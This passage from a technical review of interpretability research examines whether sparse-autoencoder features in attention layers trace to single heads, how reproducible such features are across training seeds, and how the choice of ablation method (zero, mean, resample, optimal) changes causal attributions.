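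Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which every unit could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active units to predict the layer's output equally well, and its units more often connected unrelated tokens. If most functions belonged to single heads, the restriction should have made little difference, so these results are evidence that many do not.

The comparison doesn't show how many functions are shared, because a minority of heavily shared ones could account for the whole difference. Jermyn and colleagues also often saw units that can't exist under the one-head restriction. These units attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which takes at least two heads because a head's attention shares are never negative. They describe the comparison as a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition and ask readers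 to treat all their results as preliminary. Induction was again closer to the one-head picture, because units for induction relied mainly on heads that the researchers already knew to be induction heads, and many of these units had nearly identical loadings.

### Splitting the weights

Lorsa and multitoken transcoders imitate a layer, so their units might not correspond to anything in it. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each of the model's own weight matrices as a sum of subcomponents, which are matrices that each read one direction $v$ and write one direction $u$. They train the subcomponents so that only a few matter for any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others leaves the model's output roughly unchanged. To enforce this, they search during training for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

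They applied the method to a language model with four layers of six heads each. A query subcomponent $c$ reads one direction from the current token, and a key subcomponent $c'$ reads one from an earlier token. The score that head $h$ gives to the earlier token, before the scores become attention shares, is a sum over all such pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i^{\top} v_c)\,\bigl(u_c^{h\top} R\,u_{c'}^{h}\bigr)\,(v_{c'}^{\top} x_j)$$

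Here $R$ accounts for the distance between the two tokens. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so a single pair can influence several heads at once, to different degrees.

In layer 1, no query or key subcomponent had all its weight in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, since a subcomponent can have weight in a head without affecting what the head does, so they looked more closely at three behaviours. Head 1 is an obvious previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the token just before, but the behaviour isn't confined to that head. Ablating one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly. A pair of subcomponents makes most heads attend to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, but at different ranges. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and heads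 0 and 5 attend to ones only a few tokens back.

The remaining behaviour is much more concentrated. A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches an earlier "it" or "there", which helps the model recognise phrases like "there is". This interaction is strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and close to absent elsewhere. Its near-confinement to one head is notable because the method does not favour putting a function in a single head.

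The previous-token result still leaves room for a single head to be the main cause of a feature. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what the heads copy from the tokens they attend to. The heads read from directions about as different as those of random matrices, or slightly more so, which weakly suggests that each carries different information about recent tokens. If so, the heads jointly determine where to attend, but a feature that depends on information only one of them carries would still have one main cause within the layer. The query subcomponent they ablated is also important on 96.7% of tokens and contributes to the boundary behaviour, so it may be closer to a general setting for the layer than to one function that the heads share.

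The subcomponents themselves are also open to some doubt. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested whether a language model could spot the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent. Guessing would score 0.20. Subcomponents from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 Small, but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues propose an alternative that ties each piece of a weight matrix to an activation feature, and its pieces scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on the same models. This comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because it comes from the developers of the rival method and covers one matrix per model. But it is a reason not to assume that the results from the four-layer model extend to larger ones.

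Cao and colleagues' own results point more towards specific heads. In GPT-2 Small, they found pieces that match earlier descriptions of individual heads, such as a piece for repeated names in head 3.0. Removing one query piece and one key piece suppressed the induction attention pattern of head 5.5. But they began with a circuit whose heads were already known and looked for its functions in those heads. Their results confirm that those heads do those jobs, but don't show how often other heads help.

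### Looking at whole heads

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows how a head behaves across a wide range of ordinary texts, partly to find out what kinds of function the better units would have to capture. The induction heads they examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku were easy to understand, and so was the polysemantic head that handles line widths, years and split words. When they plotted its queries, keys and outputs, the three jobs formed separate clusters. This simple description was still incomplete, because the head links the two tokens of a year strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which nothing in the earlier analysis had suggested.

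The head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions was harder to interpret. The texts that activated it most included a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions, and different features were active in each. Although this makes it look like another polysemantic head, it always attended to something the model had marked as relevant, and copied it. The features that mark relevance in different settings are nearly unrelated in the residual stream but lie close together in the head's key space. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, which they can't yet describe precisely enough to test.

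This is a problem for the census of GPT-2 Small, because an annotator who saw ten features about ten kinds of relevant content might well have called this head polysemantic. Some of the 118 heads could likewise have one job that an SAE divides among many features.

A third head, in the middle layers, seems to attend to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and wrongly assign all of them to one country. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any city in that country. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one text, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a", because another head had already written information about Zambia there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87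 to 0.08. Someone who studied this head alone could not have explained this behavior.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether attention superposition is involved in the line-width head or the multiple-choice head, and they say they know of no confirmed example of it in a real language model. Jermyn and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported significant evidence of it a year earlier, but the two groups differ mostly in the standard they apply. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only across several. Jermyn and colleagues showed that letting units use several heads improves predictions overall, which can be true even if no behaviour is that hard to see in a single head. Having three contributing heads isn't enough for the "Which" feature to meet the stricter standard, but the feature is still a counterexample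 to the idea that features generally have one head each.

### How often one head is enough

Defenders of the one-head-one-feature claim can accept most of this, because their claim is about particular features. Good candidates are head 1.6 and the "board" feature in GELU-2L, the induction units that rely on known induction heads, and perhaps the function for "it is" and "there is" in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. Defenders still need some idea of how common such cases are, because that determines how much evidence a new claim requires.

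Lorsa provides the most direct estimate. If SAE features resemble its units, then about half of the features in an attention layer of a small model would come almost entirely from one head, and more would have one clearly dominant head. Single-head causes would then be common, but not common enough to assume one for an unchecked feature. They are probably more likely than average for features that copy one specific token, and less likely for features that summarise a stretch of text, such as being inside a question, because heads that attend over different ranges can all contribute. This difference is a guess from a handful of cases.

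The chances of tracing a feature to a single head must be lower for an SAE on the residual stream, because heads in several layers can write the same feature. Jermyn and colleagues found signs of this when they trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, which contained its clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed only about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. This suggests that heads in the two layers often carry related information, and a search limited to one layer would find only some of the heads involved.

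## The case that SAE features depend on the training run

The arguments so far take the feature as given and concern how many heads produce it. The third view is that the feature itself depends on the SAE's training run. If feature F appears in one run but not in others, a head could still cause F. But F would be a direction that one SAE happened to find, and there would be little reason to think it has a special role in the model.

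How serious this is depends on how often a second SAE finds the same features, so researchers first need a rule for when two features count as the same.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

Features have no natural order, so feature 15289 of one SAE has nothing to do with feature 15289 of an SAE trained from another seed. Researchers compare directions instead. They compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction $d_i$ of the first SAE and every decoder direction $d'_j$ of the second:

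$$C_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers pair each feature of the first SAE with exactly one feature of the second, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. A pair usually counts as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7.

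Suppose two tiny SAEs have three features each, with these similarities:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Feature 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Feature 2 is closest to A, but the best total (2.10) comes from pairing 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C. Features 1 and 2 pass the threshold, but feature 3 does not, so it has no counterpart. Some researchers skip the one-to-one pairing and match each feature to its nearest neighbour, which would match both 1 and 2 to A. The number of shared features is the same either way in this example, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it hardly changes for real SAEs either.

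The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that count as the same can still point in quite different directions.

Matching decoder directions also ignores the encoder direction, which matters most for claims about causes. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They do the pairing once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

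### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. In the smaller pair, the features fell into two groups by similarity. Many had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were paired with a largely unrelated feature.

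Adding seeds reduced the number of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some orphans were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts where the feature activates, so a researcher who looked at a single SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature. But its assigned partner had an alignment of only 0.10.

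The share fell with more features and a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity. This fits an earlier result from Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024). In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they found that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small learned similar features from different seeds. They also trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, not to reconstruct its activations, and those SAEs learned quite different features from each seed.

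In two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M, the share of SAE features with a match in other runs varied widely. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features from three seeds. With $k$ at 64, about 64% of the features had a counterpart in both of the other SAEs by the decoder rule alone, but with $k$ at 256, almost none did. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used SAEs with 16,384 features, and fewer than 10% had a decoder match above 0.7, even with $k$ at 40. Differences in size and training presumably explain most of the gap between the studies. A figure such as 30% therefore describes one recipe and can't be carried over to another SAE.

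Agreement can also be misleadingly high. Lim and colleagues used the same data order for every seed, which they note probably makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose report that the Gemma Scope team told them all its SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope SAEs is weak evidence that their features would also appear with a different seed.

### Which features fail to recur

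These percentages count every feature equally, although some matter much more to the model than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature $i$ of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature at a similarity of at least 0.7:

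$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if SAE $s$ has such a feature and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the average $\hat{p}_i$ was 0.75.

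They then deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features activate on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token. Many unstable features seemed to respond to the surface form of the text. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

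The main reply to the sceptical view is that most of what an SAE captures about the model is in features that reappear when the SAE is trained with other seeds. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports this. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore seems to depend on structure the model learned in training.

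The reply is weaker for narrow features. The clearest single-head case so far, the "board" feature in GELU-2L, activates only where induction predicts one particular token, so it is presumably active on very few tokens. In *Position*, a paper arguing that consistency should be a standard test of SAEs, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that rare features are reproduced less closely across training seeds. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rarest matched features had an average similarity of 0.51 across seeds, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. A feature may also matter a great deal on the few texts where it is active but hardly affect average performance, so a test on ordinary text would barely detect its effect.

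However, activation frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular feature is stable. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one SAE without retraining it. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a stable feature above an unstable one, where guessing gives 0.5. Activation frequency scored 0.61, and a combination of six statistics scored 0.87. The best single statistic, at 0.82, was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

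### Different axes for the same space

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of many equally good ways to describe something real. To illustrate the second possibility, suppose points are scattered evenly over a sheet of paper. Any two perpendicular axes describe them equally well, so two people who choose axes independently will probably choose different ones, even though both pairs of axes describe the same sheet.

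Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable features, which don't recur from one SAE to another, still span largely the same space. An SAE's unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the main directions of that smaller space also account well for the unstable features of another SAE.

To check that this mechanism can produce instability, they built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out directions with nearly every seed. Features for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the plane itself was still partly consistent across seeds.

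The experiment shows that shared planes are enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. If many do, such features still reflect something in the model, even though sceptics are right that they are not units of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly notes that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than the features in them. The choice of axes matters for claims about heads because it could also change how many heads contribute to a feature.

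At least in Pythia-70M, the matches between stable features look genuine. A small angle between two features isn't enough to show this, because in a crowded region a new SAE will always have some direction within 46 degrees of the old feature, whether or not the two features do the same job. Lim and colleagues therefore compared activations. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

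### When matched features have different effects

Features that are active on the same tokens can still play different causal roles. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner in an SAE from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. The low end is partly due to the pairing method, the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature a partner even when there is no good match.

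Li also made the comparison at the SAE's own layer, where the relative error has a simple form:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two features' activations agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so an error of at most 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 fails even if the two features' activations are exactly proportional, because its error can't go below 0.51. Since this simpler test matched the full test's result for nearly all pairs, the usual threshold looks too lenient for claims about what ablating a feature does.

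SAE features can depend on the training method as well as the seed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, because these are easy to compare between SAEs. They removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the word's logit, the score from which the model computes the word's probability. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing control features did in 178 of 208 layers.

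The size and extent of the effect varied by SAE family, even within one language model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with community-made BatchTopK SAEs, but only 9 of 26 with Gemma Scope SAEs. Cho and colleagues also found that the word kept roughly its earlier rank among the model's candidates, as read from the same layer, for 68% of the BatchTopK features and 91% of the Gemma Scope features. This suggests that the information in many Gemma Scope features was also present elsewhere in the layer.

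A third family, Llama Scope, gave the most redundant features, with 96–98% keeping their rank. But those SAEs are for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference could come from the language model. The activation function doesn't explain the pattern. For matched words in two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features, but in a controlled comparison on one layer, JumpReLU features had a larger effect than TopK features. Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training setup, such as the data or the number of features, are responsible.

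Their tests measure what a feature does to the model's output, not which head produces the feature. Still, the features they chose should be the easiest to identify across SAEs, and even for these, anyone making a causal claim needs to name the SAE.

### Training for stability

If instability comes from the training method, better training might remove it. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Many different SAEs reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the penalty is meant to narrow the choice by favouring small weights. Under the strict rule that a feature's encoder and decoder pairings must agree, the fraction of live features shared between training runs rose from under 2% to about 35% in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. When they tried to steer the model by adding a feature's direction during text generation, the output moved towards the feature's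 concept in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

With the penalty, about 90% of the features collapsed, leaving 1,699 live features at $k = 40$ instead of 16,384. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than in percentage terms. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable number of features, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

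Song and colleagues report high consistency without a special penalty. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with about 16,000 features, reached an average similarity of 0.80 over all pairs found by the Hungarian algorithm. They chose the training settings that gave the highest score, so the figure shows what is attainable more than what is typical. It is also an average, not a count of shared features. Based on their breakdown of the similarities, about 83% of the pairs were above 0.58, a looser standard than 0.7.

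Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 agree with Paulo and Belrose's ranking, with only 0.3% of features unstable in a ReLU SAE, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity. Different measures may partly explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues average over all features, and their ReLU SAEs had many that were almost never active and matched poorly across runs. The GPT-2 comparison also shows that a more stable SAE can be less accurate, since the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations and the TopK SAE explained 89%.

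Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8%. They had more success with pooling, in which they collected features from several SAEs and used those that recurred most often to start a new one. After brief further training, the new SAE consisted mostly of stable features and reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. However, this method requires several SAEs to produce one.

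Researchers also disagree about whether full stability is possible in theory. Song and colleagues rely on a uniqueness theorem, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, that different combinations of $k$ directions never give the same sum, and that the data cover enough combinations. Under these assumptions, any two SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active features must have the same directions, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs never reconstruct the data perfectly, so the theorem describes an ideal that they may or may not come close to.

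*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues instead that tuning can't remove the variation between seeds, because the usual loss (reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty) doesn't enforce the property that uniqueness requires. But SAEs trained with that loss were the most stable type in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, so the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of how much features vary in practice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that results of this kind show failures within specified mathematical models and don't show that every trained SAE has them.

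Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the most optimistic position in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that an SAE of limited size recovers the most common ones. As an analogy, someone who has always seen trees next to sidewalks might invent one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. On this theory, larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller SAEs and add rarer features.

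To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes, the largest of which had 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that features are mostly accidents of training. Rare features could still be unstable, though, and embedding vectors may be easier to break down into basic features than the activations of a middle layer.

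### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that an SAE is a pragmatically useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, different divisions can suit different purposes, much as a region can be divided by county or by river basin.

On this view, it can still be an ordinary fact about the model that a head causes a feature. Once an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU is trained, a feature's encoder direction, bias and threshold define a fixed measurement of the model's activations. Whether a head's output raises that measurement doesn't depend on whether another SAE would have found the same direction. Likewise, a county's rainfall has real causes even though surveyors could have drawn the border elsewhere.

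A researcher can't infer from one SAE that the model itself uses F as a unit, or that the head's function is to produce it. Song and colleagues accept that single-run features are useful for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. That seems right if the one-head-one-feature claim is meant to describe how the model is organised. If the claim is meant only to explain when one particular SAE's feature activates, for instance because a monitoring system uses that SAE, an unstable feature can still have a real cause.

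## How the choice of ablation changes the answer

Even after choosing an SAE and a feature, a researcher who ablates a head must decide what to replace its output with. The replacement can be zero, an average of the head's outputs, or its output on a different text. This choice can determine which head appears to cause the feature, or whether any head does.

### The Gemma-2-2B experiment

The LessWrong experiment on feature 15289 shows how large the difference can be. The author trained the SAE on 200 million tokens, with 16,384 features and 100 active per token. The SAE explains 85% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations after layer 12, according to its model card. Google's published SAEs for the same layer explain about as much.

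To find induction features, the author built 2,000 probes, each a random prefix followed by an A B ... A sequence with a short gap. The model predicted B in about 58% of them when it ran on the SAE's reconstruction. The author scored each feature by its average activation on the probes minus its average on matched control texts, and feature 15289 scored highest.

On ordinary text, this feature activates on the second occurrence of a repeated word, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." It did not activate on exam questions preceded by four worked examples, so it seems to respond to repeated tokens rather than to learning from examples in general.

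The author then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, first with zero and then with each head's mean output over the same probes. Feature 15289 changed as follows for four of the heads:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

After the zero ablations, the author had half drafted a write-up naming head 3 as the feature's cause. The confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 did not overlap, so the difference between them was unlikely to be due to chance. But mean-ablating head 3 slightly increased the feature's activation, and mean-ablating any single head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

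Both methods supported another attribution. Feature 14740 in the same SAE responds to tokens inside parallel or repeated phrasing, and ablating head 6 lowered its activation by about 30% with either replacement.

The author's explanation is that no head ever outputs exactly zero during training, so a zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state where later computations can react unpredictably. Mean ablation, on this account, keeps the model in a familiar state and removes only the head's variation around its average, which is what the author wanted to test. This slightly overstates the case for mean ablation, because the average of many different outputs may also be a vector that the head never produces.

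The experiment covers one layer of one model, one SAE size and only artificial probes. The disagreement also appeared with two more SAE seeds, but the effect sizes come from a single run, and the author asks readers not to rely on them. The author thinks the mean-ablation result could mean either that many heads each contribute a little or that several heads can each activate the feature alone, and gives the first explanation a probability of about 60%.

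### Why the average may not move

There is a third reading, in which mean ablation of this kind gives a result near zero whatever the head does. A short calculation, which is not in the post, shows how. Hold the model's normalisation steps and the layer's MLP block fixed, so that only the direct path from the head to the feature counts. The feature's pre-activation at a token is then $c + r$, where $c$ is the head's contribution and $r$ is everything else, including the bias. With bars for averages over the probes,

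$$\bar f = \bar c + \bar r$$

Zero ablation deletes $c$, so the average falls by $\bar c$. Mean ablation puts $\bar c$ in place of $c$ on every probe, which gives

$$\bar f_{\text{mean}} = \bar c + \bar r = \bar f$$

The average pre-activation doesn't change, and this would be true even if the head supplied all of it.

For example, suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 on the probes and one head contributes 5.7 of that. This could be a repetition head, whose contribution drops to 0.2 on control texts without a repetition. Or it could be a constant head, which contributes 5.7 on every text. The ablations would give these results on the probes:

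| Replacement | Repetition head | Constant head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −57% | −57% |
| Mean over the probes | 0% | 0% |
| Mean over the control texts | −55% | 0% |

Only the mean over the control texts distinguishes the two heads. This matters because a constant head acts like an extra bias. It adds the same amount everywhere, so it helps the feature reach 10 but can't be the reason the feature activates on repetitions. With a constant head, the feature stays off on other texts only because the rest of the sum is lower there.

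The calculation also casts doubt on the author's guess that resample ablation would give a result between the other two. If each probe receives the head's output from another randomly chosen probe, the average contribution is still $\bar c$, so the average pre-activation again stays the same. Resampling from control texts would be more informative.

Simple addition produces a gap of 57 percentage points between zero and mean ablation for any head with an average contribution of 5.7 out of 10, without any unpredictable reaction to zero. The author's explanation could still be partly right, but the gap alone isn't evidence for it.

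The result is exact only for pre-activations. A feature's activation can't fall below zero, so its average can change even when the average pre-activation does not. Suppose a head contributes 2 on one probe and 8 on another, and everything else adds up to −4 on both. The feature's activations are 0 and 4, with an average of 2. After mean ablation the head contributes 5 on both probes, so both activations are 1 and the average is halved. Mean ablation over the probes can therefore detect a head that determines which probes activate the feature, but not one that raises the feature by a similar amount on all of them.

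### Which tokens go into the mean

The cancellation also depends on which tokens the mean covers, which the author doesn't specify. It occurs if they are the same tokens on which the author measured the feature. But a probe has many tokens, and the model should predict B by induction only at the last one, the second A.

The author says that the mean came from the same probes but doesn't say whether each position had its own mean. A code sample in the post inserts one stored value per head into all the probes at once. The simplest reading is that all positions share one vector, averaged over all the tokens of all the probes, but this is not certain because the sample leaves out the step that computes the average.

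A mean over all positions works much like a mean over control texts, because most tokens in a probe don't complete a repetition. If a probe has 20 tokens, and a repetition head contributes 5.7 at the last token and 0.2 at each of the other 19, its average contribution is 0.475. Replacing its contribution at the last token with that average would cut the feature by 52%, while doing the same to a constant head would still cut it by 0%.

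More generally, write $\bar c_S$ for the head's average contribution on the tokens where the researcher measures the feature, and $\bar c_R$ for its average contribution on the tokens that go into the mean. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the changes in the feature are

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -\bar c_S, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \bar c_R - \bar c_S$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $\bar c_R$, so the author's two measurements for each head are enough to work out both averages. On a scale where the activation of feature 15289 is 10, they are:

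| Head | Average where the author measured the feature | Average over the tokens in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

Suppose the mean covered all positions and the author measured the feature only at the last token. Then none of the four heads contributes more at the repetition than elsewhere, and head 3 is close to a constant head. The author's conclusion would be right, since head 3 would not make the feature respond to repetition, but the reason would be different, because zero ablation would have correctly measured a contribution that is always there.

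If the mean instead covered only the tokens where the author measured the feature, the two columns should be equal. The gaps between them would then show how much the simple sum differs from the real model, and the mean ablations would provide almost no evidence about head 3.

The result for feature 14740 makes it somewhat more likely that the experiment used a mean over all positions. In that case, head 6 would contribute about 3 out of 10 where the author measured the feature and close to nothing on the average token, so both replacements would lower the feature by 30%. A mean over the measured tokens alone could produce this drop only through the nonlinear steps, for example if head 6 determined on which probes the feature was active. The author has released the code, the SAE and the seeds, so anyone can check which mean was used.

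### Rescaling in Gemma 2

Gemma 2's normalisation step after each attention block is another possible source of disagreement. It divides the summed output of the layer's heads by its root mean square (rms), a measure of the vector's size, and then applies a fixed scale $g$ to each coordinate:

$$\text{attention output} = g \odot \frac{\sum_k h_k}{\operatorname{rms}\!\left(\sum_k h_k\right)}$$

Suppose zeroing head 3 lowers the rms from 1.4 to 1. Every other head's contribution then grows by a factor of 1.4. If the other heads together had been lowering the feature by 5, they now lower it by 7, and a feature at 10 falls to 8 even if head 3 contributes nothing to it directly. If they had been raising the feature by 5, they now raise it by 7, which hides part of any contribution from head 3.

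Mean ablation usually disturbs the scale less, because part of the head's typical output stays in the sum. It can still shrink the sum, since the mean of many different vectors is shorter than their average length. This might explain some of the small increases in the mean-ablation results. It probably can't explain the whole 57% fall, unless head 3 makes up a very large part of the layer's output or the other heads strongly suppress the feature.

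A researcher can separate the two effects by repeating the zero ablation with the rms held at its value from the normal run. Any fall that remains doesn't come from rescaling the other heads. The ablation still changes the input to the layer's MLP block, so the researcher can also hold the MLP's output at its normal value, which leaves only the direct path that the calculation assumes.

### Deletion and spoofing

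*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a more general explanation of why ablation methods disagree. Replacing a component's output can harm the model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the current text that later components need. Spoofing adds false information, which either makes the model treat the text as a different one or contradicts the signals from other components. A contradiction can produce activations unlike any the model had in training.

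Suppose induction predicts "board" as the next word of a text, and a researcher replaces an induction head's output with its output on a text where the next word should be "piano". The model loses the information that "board" comes next (deletion) and also receives a signal in favour of "piano" (spoofing). If the researcher attributes all the error to the missing head, they will overestimate the head's importance.

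Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They define a total ablation as one whose replacement carries no information about the current text. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, since even the randomly chosen output in resample ablation comes from an unrelated text. All three delete the same information, so if one does less damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. They therefore look for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

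$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. No total ablation can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's average damage is the average over the constants it might pick, and none of those does less damage than $a^*$. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

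The comparison covered every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small, using the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues studied. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the right continuation is "John". The comparison also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names. This is only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the rest of the prompt.

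| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation almost six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. The LessWrong author cites this work for the claim that the three common methods disagree by a factor of 3 to 10. But those factors compare each method with optimal ablation, so zero and mean ablation usually differ by less than a factor of 10.

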